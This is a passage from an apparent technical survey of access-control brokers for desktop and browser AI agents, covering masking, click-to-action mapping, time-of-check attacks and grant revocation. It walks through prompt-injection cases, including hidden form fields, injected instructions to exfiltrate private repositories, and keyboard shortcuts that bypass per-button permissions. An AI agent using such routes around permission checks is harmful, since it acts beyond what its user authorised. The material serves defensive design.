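INTACT thus stops information from moving between parts of a page, but the model still sees that information because it reads the whole page, a piece at a time, to choose a chunk. INTACT also trusts whatever the site's own programs deliver. On a webmail page, that would normally include the text of every message, so INTACT would treat a stranger's e-mail as the mail provider's own content and would not require consent before acting on a link in it.

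### Using information without seeing it

An agent can sometimes use information that the filter hides from it. Nikolić and colleagues let the agent ask a separate model about a masked region. That model may answer only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so an injected instruction does not fit in the answer.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to free text and masks both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. At each step, before anything reads the hidden text, the main model writes a short program that fixes which questions to ask and how to use the answers. The main model receives each text answer as a reference it cannot open, and the system inserts the real words only when it types them. A desktop agent could use this method to copy the figure from cell C14 into the draft without its main model reading the figure.

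The separate model still receives the hidden content, so the method only changes which model the content is disclosed to. For a spreadsheet cell, the broker could avoid this disclosure by reading the value directly from the accessibility tree, without a second model.

### What filtering costs

Four of these systems have measurements of how much filtering interferes with ordinary tasks:

| Source | Result without the filter | Result with the filter | Other costs |
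|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | 55.12% of tasks completed | 53.55% | About three times as long |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Most tasks completed | Similar, except where the agent needs free text | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price on ten test sites |
| Villa and colleagues | 29.9% of tasks completed | 26.6% | Extra model calls to label pages |
| Iqbal | 59.3% of plans judged suitable | 56.2% | 83 seconds to plan instead of 2.5 |

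Results varied widely around these averages. Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks five times with each of three models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, masking raised the success rate on all four test sites, by 20.4 percentage points on one of them. With Claude Opus 5, it lowered the rate by as much as 13.4 points. Masking may help some models because it removes clutter from the page. Nikolić and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the roughly 15% of tasks that became cheaper under their filter. Their agent could not complete GitLab tasks that required a free-text answer, such as naming the feature requested in an issue, until they let a user approve the text. It then did as well as an agent without a filter.

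Iqbal's figures are less certain because INTACT made plans but did not carry them out. A language model judged the plans, and on 3.7% of the tasks it found only the conventional planner's plan suitable.

All four sets of measurements come from web pages and concern filters that hide or isolate text written by strangers. Hiding an unrelated chat should interfere with the agent's task less than hiding a review it has to read. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on native desktop applications.

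### Inference, and what the agent has already seen

Even a perfect filter would let the agent work out some of what it hides. In Sharma and Grossman's example, an agent may read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is labeled "weekly", the agent knows about one of next week's appointments. They consider it debatable whether the application's mapping is at fault, and leave the problem outside what AC4A enforces.

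Such inferences are easy in a spreadsheet. If the agent may see a total *T* and every entry except *x*, it can calculate *x* by subtracting the other entries from *T*. The size of a mask also suggests how long the hidden message is. Questions about a masked region can reveal much more. With *k* yes-or-no answers, an agent can distinguish up to 2^*k* possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to find a salary below one million pounds to the nearest pound. Restricting answers to fixed types keeps instructions from reaching the agent, but the agent can still learn secrets. A broker that checks each request separately will not detect these leaks, because each observation is permitted.

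The broker also cannot take back what it has already shown. If a chat notification appears in a screenshot, withdrawing the grant only prevents further views. AC4A would cover an element again as soon as its permission disappeared, but the earlier screenshot may remain in the model's context because the harness sends a record of previous steps with each new request. The harness can delete the screenshot from that record, but not from the model provider's logs or from anything the agent has since written. Choudhary and colleagues therefore keep only masked observations in the agent's history, and continue to mask a hidden value after the system has typed it into a visible field. Otherwise the next screenshot would show the agent the withheld text, and the agent could pass it on through a later permitted action.

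## How can a click or keystroke be tied to a permitted action?

After filtering the screenshot, the broker must also check the action the agent sends back, which may be only a screen position or a series of keys. The broker has to work out which verb and resource this input corresponds to before it can compare the request with a grant.

### From a coordinate to an effect

Suppose the draft to Ana is open and the agent asks for a click at (900, 240), where the Send button happens to be. The click takes effect in four steps:

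1. The X server or the compositor finds the topmost window at that point and passes the event to the program that owns it. This search is known as hit-testing.
2. The program's toolkit searches the controls inside the window and finds the Send button.
3. The toolkit calls the button's handler, the function that the program's developer attached to it.
4. The handler looks up the open draft and its recipients and passes the message to the mail server.

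| Stage | What a broker can identify | Grant it can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's request | A click at (900, 240) | None |
| After the window search | The draft window | Click anywhere in this window |
| After the control search | The button named Send | Activate Send |
| In the handler | A function in the mail program's code | None, unless someone has analysed the code |
| At the mail server | A message and its recipients | Send to Ana, if the broker can read the traffic |

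The broker has to decide before the first step, so it must run both searches itself in advance. It can get the window from the desktop and query AT-SPI for the element at the click point. The mail program's own code then handles the click, and a broker normally cannot follow what happens there. The control is therefore the last stage at which a broker outside the application can identify both a verb and a resource.

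Clicking the control the user intended may still have an effect the user did not intend. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives a worked example, without measurements, of a web contact form with a hidden field that sends the message to an attacker's address. The agent fills in the form and clicks Submit, as the user asked. A confirmation prompt that shows only the word "Submit" does not help, because the user approves it. The paper proposes reading all the form's fields before submission, noticing that the user never mentioned this address, and showing it to the user with refusal as the default.

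A similar problem occurs in mail because a sender can specify a separate reply address, which the Reply button then puts in the draft. A grant to activate Reply on Ana's message does not determine who will receive the answer, so the broker or the user also has to check the recipient field.

### Keys that write and keys that send

The desktop delivers a keystroke, which has no position, to whichever window has the focus. That window's program usually compares the keystroke with its shortcuts and, if none matches, passes it to the selected text field.

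In many mail programs, Ctrl+Enter sends the open draft. An agent with permission to send keys to the draft window can therefore write a reply and send it without clicking the Send button. Permission to set the text of the reply body does not allow this. The broker passes the new text to the mail program through AT-SPI, and the program replaces the contents of the field without any key event that could trigger a shortcut.

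A broker that blocks shortcuts for sending mail, such as Ctrl+Enter, would need a list of shortcuts for every program, and users can often change them. The agent could also press Tab until the Send button has the focus and then press the space bar. Some mail programs treat single letters as commands when the message list has the focus, so an agent that types a sentence in the wrong place may archive or delete messages.

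Setting text can also cause harm in some applications. In a spreadsheet, text that starts with an equals sign becomes a formula, and in some spreadsheets a formula can fetch a web address. A grant to set text in a cell should therefore limit what the agent may put there.

### The objection that clicks have no fixed meaning

Christodorescu and colleagues call rules about clicks and keystrokes "non-sensical". They contrast agents with Android apps, which must request protected services, such as the camera, through an interface that gives each request a defined meaning. An agent's clicks don't pass through such an interface. Rules about clicks break easily, while a higher-level rule such as "do not send mail" may not correspond to anything the system can enforce. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

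The objection concerns browser agents, and Christodorescu and colleagues point to a solution for them. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a system that intercepts the HTTP requests an agent's browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks or types, an operation on the user's data reaches the site as a request. If a webmail site uses different requests for saving a draft and sending it, a policy can allow saving and refuse sending, even if the agent uses the Ctrl+Enter shortcut to send. The website's developers have to explain what their requests mean.

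Desktop applications have no common layer of this kind. A native mail program may send its messages over an encrypted connection that the broker cannot read, and changing a cell in an open spreadsheet produces no network request. The objection is right about permissions for raw input, such as those of the RemoteDesktop portal. It is weaker against rules about named controls, because a user can understand "activate Send". The difficulty is reliably identifying which control the agent's action will affect.

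### Acting on the control instead of the position

The agent can request a control, such as the Send button, by its identity in the accessibility tree instead of by screen coordinates. The broker activates the control through the accessibility interface and knows the verb and the resource from the request itself.

The macOS tools built by Liu and colleagues act on named controls when they can. If an application publishes no usable element, they may click on the centre of some visible text instead. On tasks whose applications had useful accessibility trees, OpenAI's Codex completed 55.3% with the tools and 45.2% without them, so acting on named controls seems to help agents as well as brokers. Reading the tree takes little time. When an agent scheduled a meeting in Zoom, the tree grew to more than 400 elements, and the tools read it in under a second.

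The fallback is convenient for the agent but makes access control harder. When the tools click on the centre of the word "Send", they can't identify the button, and the word might belong to a heading or to a sentence in an e-mail. A broker should treat such a click as a separate verb that needs its own grant, though some applications would be almost unusable without that grant. Liu and colleagues found that the timeline in a video editor and the message area in a chat program often required visual control. They also warn that some programs list an action in the tree that does not work reliably.

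### CSAgent maps a click to a policy

The other reply accepts coordinates and reconstructs their meaning. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, describe CSAgent, which does most of this work before the agent runs:

1. A language model reads the application's source code and finds the handlers, along with the identifiers of the controls that trigger them.
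2. A program-analysis tool traces which other functions each handler calls, and so what pressing the control actually does.
3. The model classifies each function as harmless, safe under certain conditions or dangerous. For a conditional function, it predicts why a user might want it and writes a set of rules for each reason. Developers can then correct the rules.

In the e-mail example, if the user asked to compose and send a message, the rules require that the user supplied the recipients. If the user asked to send an existing draft, the rules require that a valid draft is selected.

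When the agent tries to click, CSAgent captures the tree of controls on the screen and uses the click's coordinates to find the target. It uses the control's identifiers to look up a function, then uses that function and the user's intention to look up a set of rules. To save time, a language model extracts the intention while the agent is planning. It works from the user's original instruction, which keeps text from strangers out of the decision. CSAgent allows the click only if every rule holds. Otherwise, it asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what is wrong. In the mail example, the click at (900, 240) would lead to the function that sends mail, and the user's request for an unsent draft should match none of the reasons for sending.

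Gong and colleagues fix the rules in advance partly because language models write them inconsistently. When a model repeatedly wrote policies for the same functions, the versions had an average similarity of 0.76 out of 1, even at the model's most predictable setting. Developers can review and improve a fixed set of rules, and every user gets the same ones.

The evaluation used three benchmarks, only one of which involved a graphical interface:

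| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Extra time | Extra text processed by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Shell commands | 0.11% | Under 5% | 200% |
| AgentDojo | API calls | 1.97% | 48.46% | 33.57% |
| AndroidWorld | Taps and typing on Android | 1.21% | Under 5% | 6.55% |

Without protection, 47.18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With a comparison system that wrote its policies while the agent was running, 4.82% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 5.09% on AndroidWorld.

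CSAgent's results varied more than its headline figures of 99.36% of attacks blocked and 6.83% extra time suggest. The first figure is based on a geometric mean, which gives great weight to the lowest value. With an ordinary average, CSAgent blocked about 98.9% of attacks. The ordinary average of the extra time would be at least 16%, because AgentDojo alone took nearly 50% longer.

CSAgent reduced agents' task success by 9.33% on average. The loss was below 5% on AgentBench and AndroidWorld but larger on AgentDojo, where many tasks depend on information from e-mail and websites, which Gong and colleagues treated as untrusted. Under attack, agents on AgentDojo completed 35.48% of their original tasks with CSAgent, compared with 53.75% without protection. The test ended a task as soon as a check failed, so some of these tasks might have been completed if a user could approve the blocked step.

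The AndroidWorld result is the most relevant to desktops, but it came from prepared cases, not live attacks. Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that did not match them, then counted how many mismatches the rules missed. The test shows that the rules catch many wrong actions, but not how well they would stop someone trying to get around them. After one round of corrections, CSAgent blocked every case on AgentBench and AndroidWorld, but these were the same cases that had revealed the gaps.

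Applying the method to a Linux desktop would take further work. Android gives many controls a resource identifier that links the screen to the source code, whereas desktop toolkits vary in what they publish. The method also needs the source code, which makers of commercial desktop programs rarely release. Because the lookup starts from a screen coordinate, a keyboard shortcut such as Ctrl+Enter would need a separate mapping.

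### The screen can change before the click arrives

All these lookups describe the screen at one moment. While the agent waits for its model, something else may appear at the point it is about to click. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for an action *a* as

Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u)

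where *s*_c is the state of the page when the agent observed it, *s*_u is the state when the action takes effect, and Bind gives the element or value to which the action refers in each state.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating a virtual Ubuntu desktop. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A notification or dialogue box needs only a fraction of a second to appear.

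Xu then tested three kinds of interference during this delay. A new window could appear over the desktop, a window that was already open but hidden could come to the front over the agent's target, or a web page could change without looking any different. Before each click, Xu's defence made three checks:

1. It compared a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same square in the agent's screenshot.
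2. It compared the rest of the screen and stopped if more than 0.2% of the pixels had changed.
3. It looked for new windows with words such as "security" or "alert" in their titles.

| Interference | Clicks diverted without the checks | Cases stopped by the checks |
|---|---|---|
| New banner or dialogue | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| New window that fills the screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Hidden window comes to the front | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
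| Invisible change to a web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45, by chance |

The hidden window shows why one check is not enough. The first check caught it every time. The second missed it because it changed only the area around the target, which that check ignores, and the third missed it because it was already in the list of windows. None of the three could detect the invisible change, because they examine only pixels and windows. Xu suggests also checking the web page's structure.

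The attacker in these tests already runs programs in the user's session. Under X11, such a program could send its own clicks, so it would gain little by diverting the agent's. The study is better evidence that clicks can land on the wrong target than that attackers need this method. A click can also land on the wrong target without an attacker, whenever a dialogue opens at the wrong moment.

The checks took less than 0.1 seconds and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, which would be a nuisance in tasks with hundreds of actions. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is a square about 64 pixels wide. The smallest banner in the tests changed 1.1% of the screen, so a harmless notification of the same size would also stop the agent.

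### Why the right button is not always enough

Jiang and colleagues studied the same problem in browsers, with ten open-source agents and 14 test cases. The seven agents that clicked at coordinates failed in every case. The other three, which acted on page elements, were unaffected when an advertisement or a pop-up moved the target, but failed whenever a value changed or a time limit expired. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. The agent clicked the intended button even though the price was now over the limit. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which concerns Android, also distinguishes agents that tap at coordinates from those that name a component.

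The same can happen with a mail program's shared Reply button. If the user selects Ben's message while the agent is planning to reply to Ana, the button will reply to Ben, and comparing the pixels around it would not reveal the change. The broker therefore has to check the selected message just before the click.

Jiang and colleagues' defence records every relevant change to a page's structure, text and layout after the agent observes the page. If it finds any before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. With an agent that had previously failed all 14 test cases, it prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. A warning in the agent's instructions had made no measurable difference. However, many websites constantly refresh their advertisements, and each refresh can cause an unnecessary interruption.

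About 0.13 seconds still passed between the final check and the click. To eliminate this gap, the browser would have to perform the check and the action as one operation. Jiang and colleagues propose a request that includes a condition, such as the identity of the button and the values around it. The browser would carry out the request only if the condition still held. AT-SPI has no such conditional request for desktop applications.

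A fresh check also cannot help if the agent misread the screen. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes a separate program that examines both the image at the click target and the agent's stated reason for clicking. According to Xu, someone has to prepare a collection of permitted targets and intentions for each place the program runs. The paper leaves typing-heavy work to future research, so the method does not yet cover the keyboard shortcut that sends the draft.

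### Binding an action to one observation

Praefectus, an open-source library for carrying out agents' actions, refuses any action whose target has changed since the agent observed it. Its documentation divides the work between the library and a host, the trusted program that decides what the agent may do:

1. Praefectus reads the accessibility tree and gives each element a short tag, such as e1.
2. The agent proposes an action on one of the tags. The host replaces the tag with a full record of the target, which includes the observation and its expiry time, the process, the window, the display layout, the element's identity and a fingerprint of the element.
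3. If the host approves, it signs a grant for the session. The grant has its own expiry time and contains a hash of the action, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes.
4. Praefectus checks the signature and compares the record with the live desktop. It refuses if the element is missing, hidden, disabled, ambiguous or different, or if the program has restarted.
5. It performs the action and, where possible, checks the result. After setting text, for instance, it reads the field again and compares the contents with what the agent requested.

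Such a grant is far narrower than permission to use a window. If the agent got approval for one reply and then tried to insert another, the hash would not match. If the mail program crashed during step 5, Praefectus would report the outcome as unknown and would not retry automatically.

Praefectus also treats clicks, typing and key combinations as separate operations, and it can activate an element or set its value through the accessibility interface. On Linux and Windows, it can't send artificial keystrokes to one chosen process, so it refuses to send them at all unless the host turns on a setting. A host that leaves this setting off can let the agent activate Reply and set the text of the draft without also letting it use the Ctrl+Enter shortcut.

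Praefectus has weaker protection for requests to open an application, manage a window or write to the clipboard. These requests identify their targets by name or not at all, and they lack the record that protects other actions. The documentation lists clicks as available on every platform but elsewhere describes how the built-in software rejects them. It includes no measurements of how often Praefectus stops a wrong action or refuses a correct one, and there appears to be no independent evaluation.

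The fingerprint describes the element the agent acts on. The shared Reply button's fingerprint might not change when the user selects Ben's message, so the host would have to check separately that Ana's message is still selected. The selection could still change between that check and the button's activation. The broker can catch this mistake afterwards by reading the new draft's recipient before it grants permission to write in the draft.

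## When does a grant end, and what does withdrawal undo?

Once the broker has checked the new draft's recipient, it can let the agent write there, but it also needs to know when to end that permission. If a grant outlasts its purpose, the agent keeps a power it no longer needs and can still use it by mistake or in response to a stranger's e-mail. Santos-Grueiro calls this lingering authority.

### Four ways for a grant to end

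| Ending | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Any grant, as a last resort | The clock has no connection with the work |
| Number of uses | Single actions, such as activating Reply | One observation may already disclose everything |
| End of a subtask | Access needed for one step | The broker needs a reliable sign that the step is over |
| Withdrawal by the user | Changes of mind and visible mistakes | The user has to notice and act |

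A grant can carry several of these conditions, and it ends when the first one is met. The grant to activate Reply, for example, allowed one use within 20 minutes. Only the time limit still ends the grant if nothing else happens, such as when the agent crashes or the user goes to lunch. A portal permission that the user has made persistent has no such limit, because each use of a restore token returns a new one.

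Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, proposed ending a grant with its subtask for programs that call one another without mutual trust. The calling program marks which of the capabilities it passes are temporary. The system keeps its own record of these and revokes them when the called program returns. It can time the revocation exactly because it carries out the return itself. A desktop task such as "Finish the reply to Ana" has no such return, so a desktop broker has to infer from other events when the task has ended.

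### Why copies are hard to take back

Suppose program A gives program B a capability for an object X and later wants it back. In an ordinary capability system, B may have copied the capability and passed copies to other programs. Giving B a weaker capability achieves nothing, because B can keep the old one. Redell goes through the other obvious remedies:

- A could search B's memory and delete every copy. B might move copies around during the search, and some may already have left B.
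- The system could forbid copying. B could then no longer pass the capability to a program that it calls for help.
- The owner of X could change the object's internal identifier. This disables every capability for X at once, including those of programs that should keep access.

His better answer is an intermediary he calls a caretaker. A keeps the capability for X inside a small program C and gives B only a capability to call C. To use X, B calls C, which accesses X on B's behalf. B can copy its capability freely, since every copy leads to C. To revoke access, A takes away C's capability for X, and all the copies stop working at the same time.

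Calling a program for every access is slow, so Redell replaces the caretaker with a link, a tiny piece of storage that holds one capability. B receives an indirect capability that points to the link. The system follows it whenever B uses X, but never lets B take out the capability stored there. B can add a link of its own before passing access to D. The rights that D can use are then those present at every step of the chain:

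*P* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

If B empties its link, D loses access and B keeps it. If A empties the first link, both lose it.

Early capability machines rarely supported revocation. According to the survey *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, only IBM's System/38 attempted it among the machines covered. Some of its capabilities named an object but contained no rights. The system looked up the rights in a table at each use, and the object's owner could change the table.

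A desktop broker can revoke access in the same way, since it already stands between the agent and the desktop and keeps the list of grants. Even if the agent saves a handle or gives it to a helper, the handle works only through the broker. But if the broker gives the agent a direct connection, for instance to the accessibility bus, the agent can keep using that connection after the broker deletes the grant from its list.

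Redell also noticed that a link must never be reused for a different object. If the broker called Ana's draft "field 5", ended that grant and later gave the same name to Ben's draft, an agent that remembered "field 5" could write in Ben's draft. To end a grant safely, the broker must therefore never reuse its handle.

### PORTICO closes a grant when the subtask ends

PORTICO, the coding-agent system whose opaque handles come close to strict capabilities, applies these ideas to AI agents. Before a task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may ask for later, what ends each temporary grant, and what it may never do. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one program file into a second file, which handles serialization (turning data into a storable form). It starts with access to the first file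 and its tests. The second file then passes through four stages:

1. **Request.** The agent asks for the second file. PORTICO looks for a rule in the contract that covers the request. The agent can select a rule but cannot write one, so when it asks for some unrelated packaging notes, PORTICO refuses.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles for the file and its test and adds them to the tools it offers the agent at the next step. The agent has not yet read anything.
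3. **Invoke.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles. Each time, PORTICO checks that the handle belongs to this task, this resource, this kind of operation and a grant that is still open.
4. **Close.** When the tests pass, PORTICO ends the grant, removes the handles from the agent's tools and rejects any later attempt to use them.

Each handle belongs to one epoch, the period during which a particular grant is open. If the agent regains access to the same file, PORTICO starts a new epoch with new handles, and the old ones remain invalid.

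PORTICO opens or closes a grant only in response to a trusted event: the result of a test that it launched itself, a change of phase reported by the program that organises the work, or an approval or withdrawal from a person whose identity it has checked. The agent's text does not count as a trusted event. If the model writes that a subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the claim and takes no other action. The agent also cannot reopen a closed grant by explaining why it needs the file again, because reopening requires a new trusted event.

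Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them:

| Test | Attempt after the grant had closed | Allowed by PORTICO | Allowed without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reading | Read the file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Prepared sequence of calls | Write through the old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Scripted agent | Change a file or Git data, or contact a network address | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
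| Live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B | The same three kinds of action | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the late-reading test, both versions completed all ten tasks, so revocation did not block any of them. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because a system that never revokes will accept an old handle and one that revokes correctly will reject it. The tests confirm that PORTICO works as designed in a handful of cases. In the tests of harmful actions, the attempts came from a script or a planted instruction, so the results do not show how often an agent would misuse an old grant in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that they do.

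When a grant closes, PORTICO rejects old handles and shortens the menu of actions the agent can propose. A variant that rejected old handles but kept a broad menu also allowed none of the 6 harmful actions in either the scripted or the live test, so the protection comes from the check made when a handle is used. A short menu may save the agent some futile requests, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 proposals and the variant 84, while in another set PORTICO blocked 48 and the variant 39.

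On a set of 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra files, an agent that could request temporary grants succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 21% for one confined to its starting permissions. But revoking grants can keep an agent from finishing its task. In a supplementary test on real software projects, covering 42 combinations of task and model setup, PORTICO completed 31, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some grants closed too early, some contracts offered no trusted way to reopen them, and some models failed to ask again.

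All of this concerns coding agents, and Santos-Grueiro did not test browser tools. The guarantees hold only if every action passes through PORTICO and PORTICO's catalogue correctly states which resource and effect each call involves. The second condition is harder to meet on a graphical desktop than in a file system.

### The same timeline for the e-mail

PORTICO's method would give the five grants in the spreadsheet and e-mail task a timeline such as this:

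| Event | How the broker knows | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | The user has approved it | The grants for C14, Ana's message and the Reply button open |
| The reply opens | The broker activated the button and has read the recipient | The Reply grant is used up; the two grants for the draft open |
| The figure is in the draft | The broker compares the draft with C14 | The grant for C14 closes |
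| The user sends or discards the reply | The reply window closes | The grants for Ana's message and the draft close |
| 20 minutes pass | The clock | Anything still open closes |

The third row is the least certain. The agent might write "£1.2 million" where the cell contains 1200000, and a simple comparison would miss the match. The grant would then stay open until the time limit, which is no worse than having no closing rule. A coincidental match would close the grant too soon. Office work offers few signals that a task is finished as clear as passing tests are for a coding agent.

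If Ana's message contains "please check the spreadsheet again for last year's total", the agent may ask for C14 again after the grant has closed. The grant stays closed until the user approves the request. The broker must make sure the approval comes from the user's own mouse or keyboard. If the agent could click the broker's Allow button, it could reopen any grant.

### Actions already in progress

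A user may withdraw a grant while the agent is using it. Let *t*₁ be the time at which the broker checks an action, *t*₂ the time of the withdrawal and *t*₃ the time at which the action takes effect. The trouble arises when

*t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃

because the broker has already approved the action and the desktop carries it out after the user has said no.

An action may run long after the broker checks it. If an agent sends several actions in one batch and the broker checks them all at the start, the last may run many seconds later. An action may also wait for a confirmation, or for a program that has stopped responding. Santos-Grueiro gives two acceptable ways to handle this delay. The system can put withdrawals and actions into a single order, so that each withdrawal comes clearly before or after each effect, or it can check the handle again immediately before the effect, as Agent libOS does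 with its permissions. Otherwise, a withdrawal stops only actions that the system has not yet approved. PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time, so they did not cover this case.

A desktop broker could use a lock, which only one part of a program can hold at a time. The broker would take the lock, check that the grant is still open, pass the action to the desktop and release the lock. All withdrawals go through the broker and would need the same lock, so none could happen between the check and the handover. The lock would not prevent changes on the screen during that time, such as a dialogue opening under the pointer, because other programs can change the screen without taking the lock.

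The lock protects only until the broker hands the request to the application. If the broker has sent a busy mail program a request to replace the draft's text, the program may do so a few seconds after the user withdraws the grant, and AT-SPI has no general way to recall the request. A broker that types the text key by key can stop partway, but may leave half a sentence. In either case, the broker should tell the user that one action had already started, not just that access has ended.

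### Removing one of two overlapping grants

Withdrawing a permission can also fail to remove any access, because another permission may cover the same thing. AC4A checks whether an agent's permissions together cover a request. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a calendar agent has one permission to read all of 2026 and another to read October 2026. If the user created the permission for the year first, AC4A flags the October one as redundant. If the October one came first, both stay on the list.

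Suppose the user now deletes the October entry, expecting to hide that month. The agent can still read it, because the permission for the year covers it. Deleting the entry for the year instead removes every month except October. In general, removing a grant *g* takes away only

*R*(*g*) \ ⋃ *R*(*h*), taken over every other live grant *h* for the same verb,

where *R*(*g*) is the set of resources that *g* covers. For the October entry, this set is empty. Sharma and Grossman leave users to manage such overlaps themselves.

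The result is not always a mistake. In one of Redell's examples, two programs each give a third program a capability for the same object, and he wants the third to keep one capability if the other is revoked. That makes sense when two people have each decided to share something, but it makes less sense when one user granted both permissions and now wants to end the agent's access to October.

Such a user wants to withdraw access to a resource, whichever grant provides it. The broker could check whether the remaining grants still cover October, using the same subtraction it uses to check a request. It could then warn the user that the agent can still read that month under the permission for 2026, and offer to delete that permission too or to add a denial for October that overrides it, as Agent libOS allows.

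### Leases that lapse to a small baseline

Most of these difficulties are milder if grants are short. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent permanently hold only a small baseline of permissions and borrow anything else on a lease. The agent's owner limits what it may borrow. More powerful operations get shorter leases, of at most *L*/*w* minutes, where *w* is the operation's weight. With *L* = 60 and weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, the agent could borrow read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for just under seven.

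Each borrowed permission also uses units from the agent's budget for every minute the agent holds it. The rate rises if the agent makes many requests or comes close to a combination of powers that the rules forbid. The agent sees the rates before it acts, and it can return a permission early to save units. Each permission ends when its lease does, and all of them end at once if the budget runs out. PORTICO ignores an agent's claim to have finished, but accepting an early return is fairly safe because it can only reduce the agent's power. At worst, an injected instruction makes the agent return a permission it still needs, which stalls the task.

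The budget limits how much power the agent can hold for how long. Let *e*(*t*) be the total weight of the permissions borrowed at time *t*, *b* the budget at the start and *r* the number of units added per minute. Over *T* minutes, unless the owner adds more,

∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* ≤ *b* + *rT*

A separate program issues and withdraws the permissions, so the limit does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent can exceed the limit slightly if a withdrawal takes time to reach every server.

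Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a simulated coding agent. To repair a failing build, the agent borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six, then returns both. This uses 93 units of the budget. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second simulation, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out.

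That is ample time to copy all eight. A separate rule against the forbidden combination, not the budget, prevents the agent from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit bounds exposure, not harm. They recommend that powers whose misuse cannot be undone require approval for each use or be unavailable.

The simulation's numbers were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, and its benefits have not been tested with real agents. A model might ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. Leases would still expire in both cases, but the hoped-for change in the agent's behaviour is only a hypothesis.

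### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing a grant changes only what the broker will allow next. If the agent has already sent the reply, Ana still has it. If the agent has overwritten C14 and saved the file, the wrong number stays there until someone restores an earlier version. A rule the agent created to forward incoming mail to a stranger runs on the mail server, so it keeps forwarding mail after the agent loses access to the mailbox. A user who withdraws a grant because something looked wrong therefore needs a list of what the agent did with it. PORTICO records every grant, permitted action, refusal and closing, and a desktop broker could show the user a similar log when they withdraw a grant.

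What the agent has read also stays in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore restrict what the agent may do afterwards. They give each permission up to three labels, which record whether it exposes the agent to untrusted input, gives access to sensitive data, or either opens a channel to the outside or lets the agent change something. A session collects the labels of every permission the agent has held and keeps them after the permissions end. No session may hold all three labels. The labels disappear only when the system discards the session's context and memory.

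In the e-mail task, Ana's message would count as untrusted input and the spreadsheet as sensitive data. If whoever assigns the labels treats Send as an outside channel and an unsent draft as harmless, the agent could write the reply but never get a grant to send it in that session, even after both observe grants had ended. The rule would also block an honest request, so if the user wanted the agent to send Ana the figure, the owner would have to approve an exception. The labels do not follow information that leaves the session. If an unrelated agent opened the saved draft the next day, its session would not be labeled as having sensitive data, even though the draft contains the figure from C14.

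## Who decides what to grant, and how well?

An owner who approves an exception so that the agent can send Ana the figure is deciding what to grant. Someone has to make the same kind of decision about every other grant the agent holds. Sharma and Grossman deliberately leave this decision out of AC4A, which enforces permissions but does not determine what they should be. A broker enforces even a careless grant, so the protection depends on who chooses the grants and how well they choose.

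### Five sources of a grant

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what the task is for and what is private | Often can't tell what an action will do inside an application |
| Administrator | Knows the organisation's obligations | Does not know today's task |
| Application's developer | Knows what each control does | Does not know which message or cell the user means |
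| Rule written in advance | Gives the same answer every time | May not fit a case its author did not foresee |
| Model that infers needs from the request | Can list the needs of a new task in seconds | Can misread the request or follow a stranger's text |

These sources can work together. In the e-mail example, the mail program's developer could describe what Reply and Send do, and a company's administrator could bar agents from password managers. Only the user can say that the agent should answer Ana's message and not Ben's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may request something the organisation prohibits, and that an organisation may give an agent tools that a particular user is not allowed to use. The broker therefore has to check a new grant against both the organisation's limits and the user's own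 permissions.

Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" also requires a way to recognise deletion. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort agents' tools into categories by reading their names, descriptions and input formats. Under a simulated "never" rule, 14% of the tools in the forbidden category got through, and 4% of the others were wrongly blocked. Yan concludes that this sorting is too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

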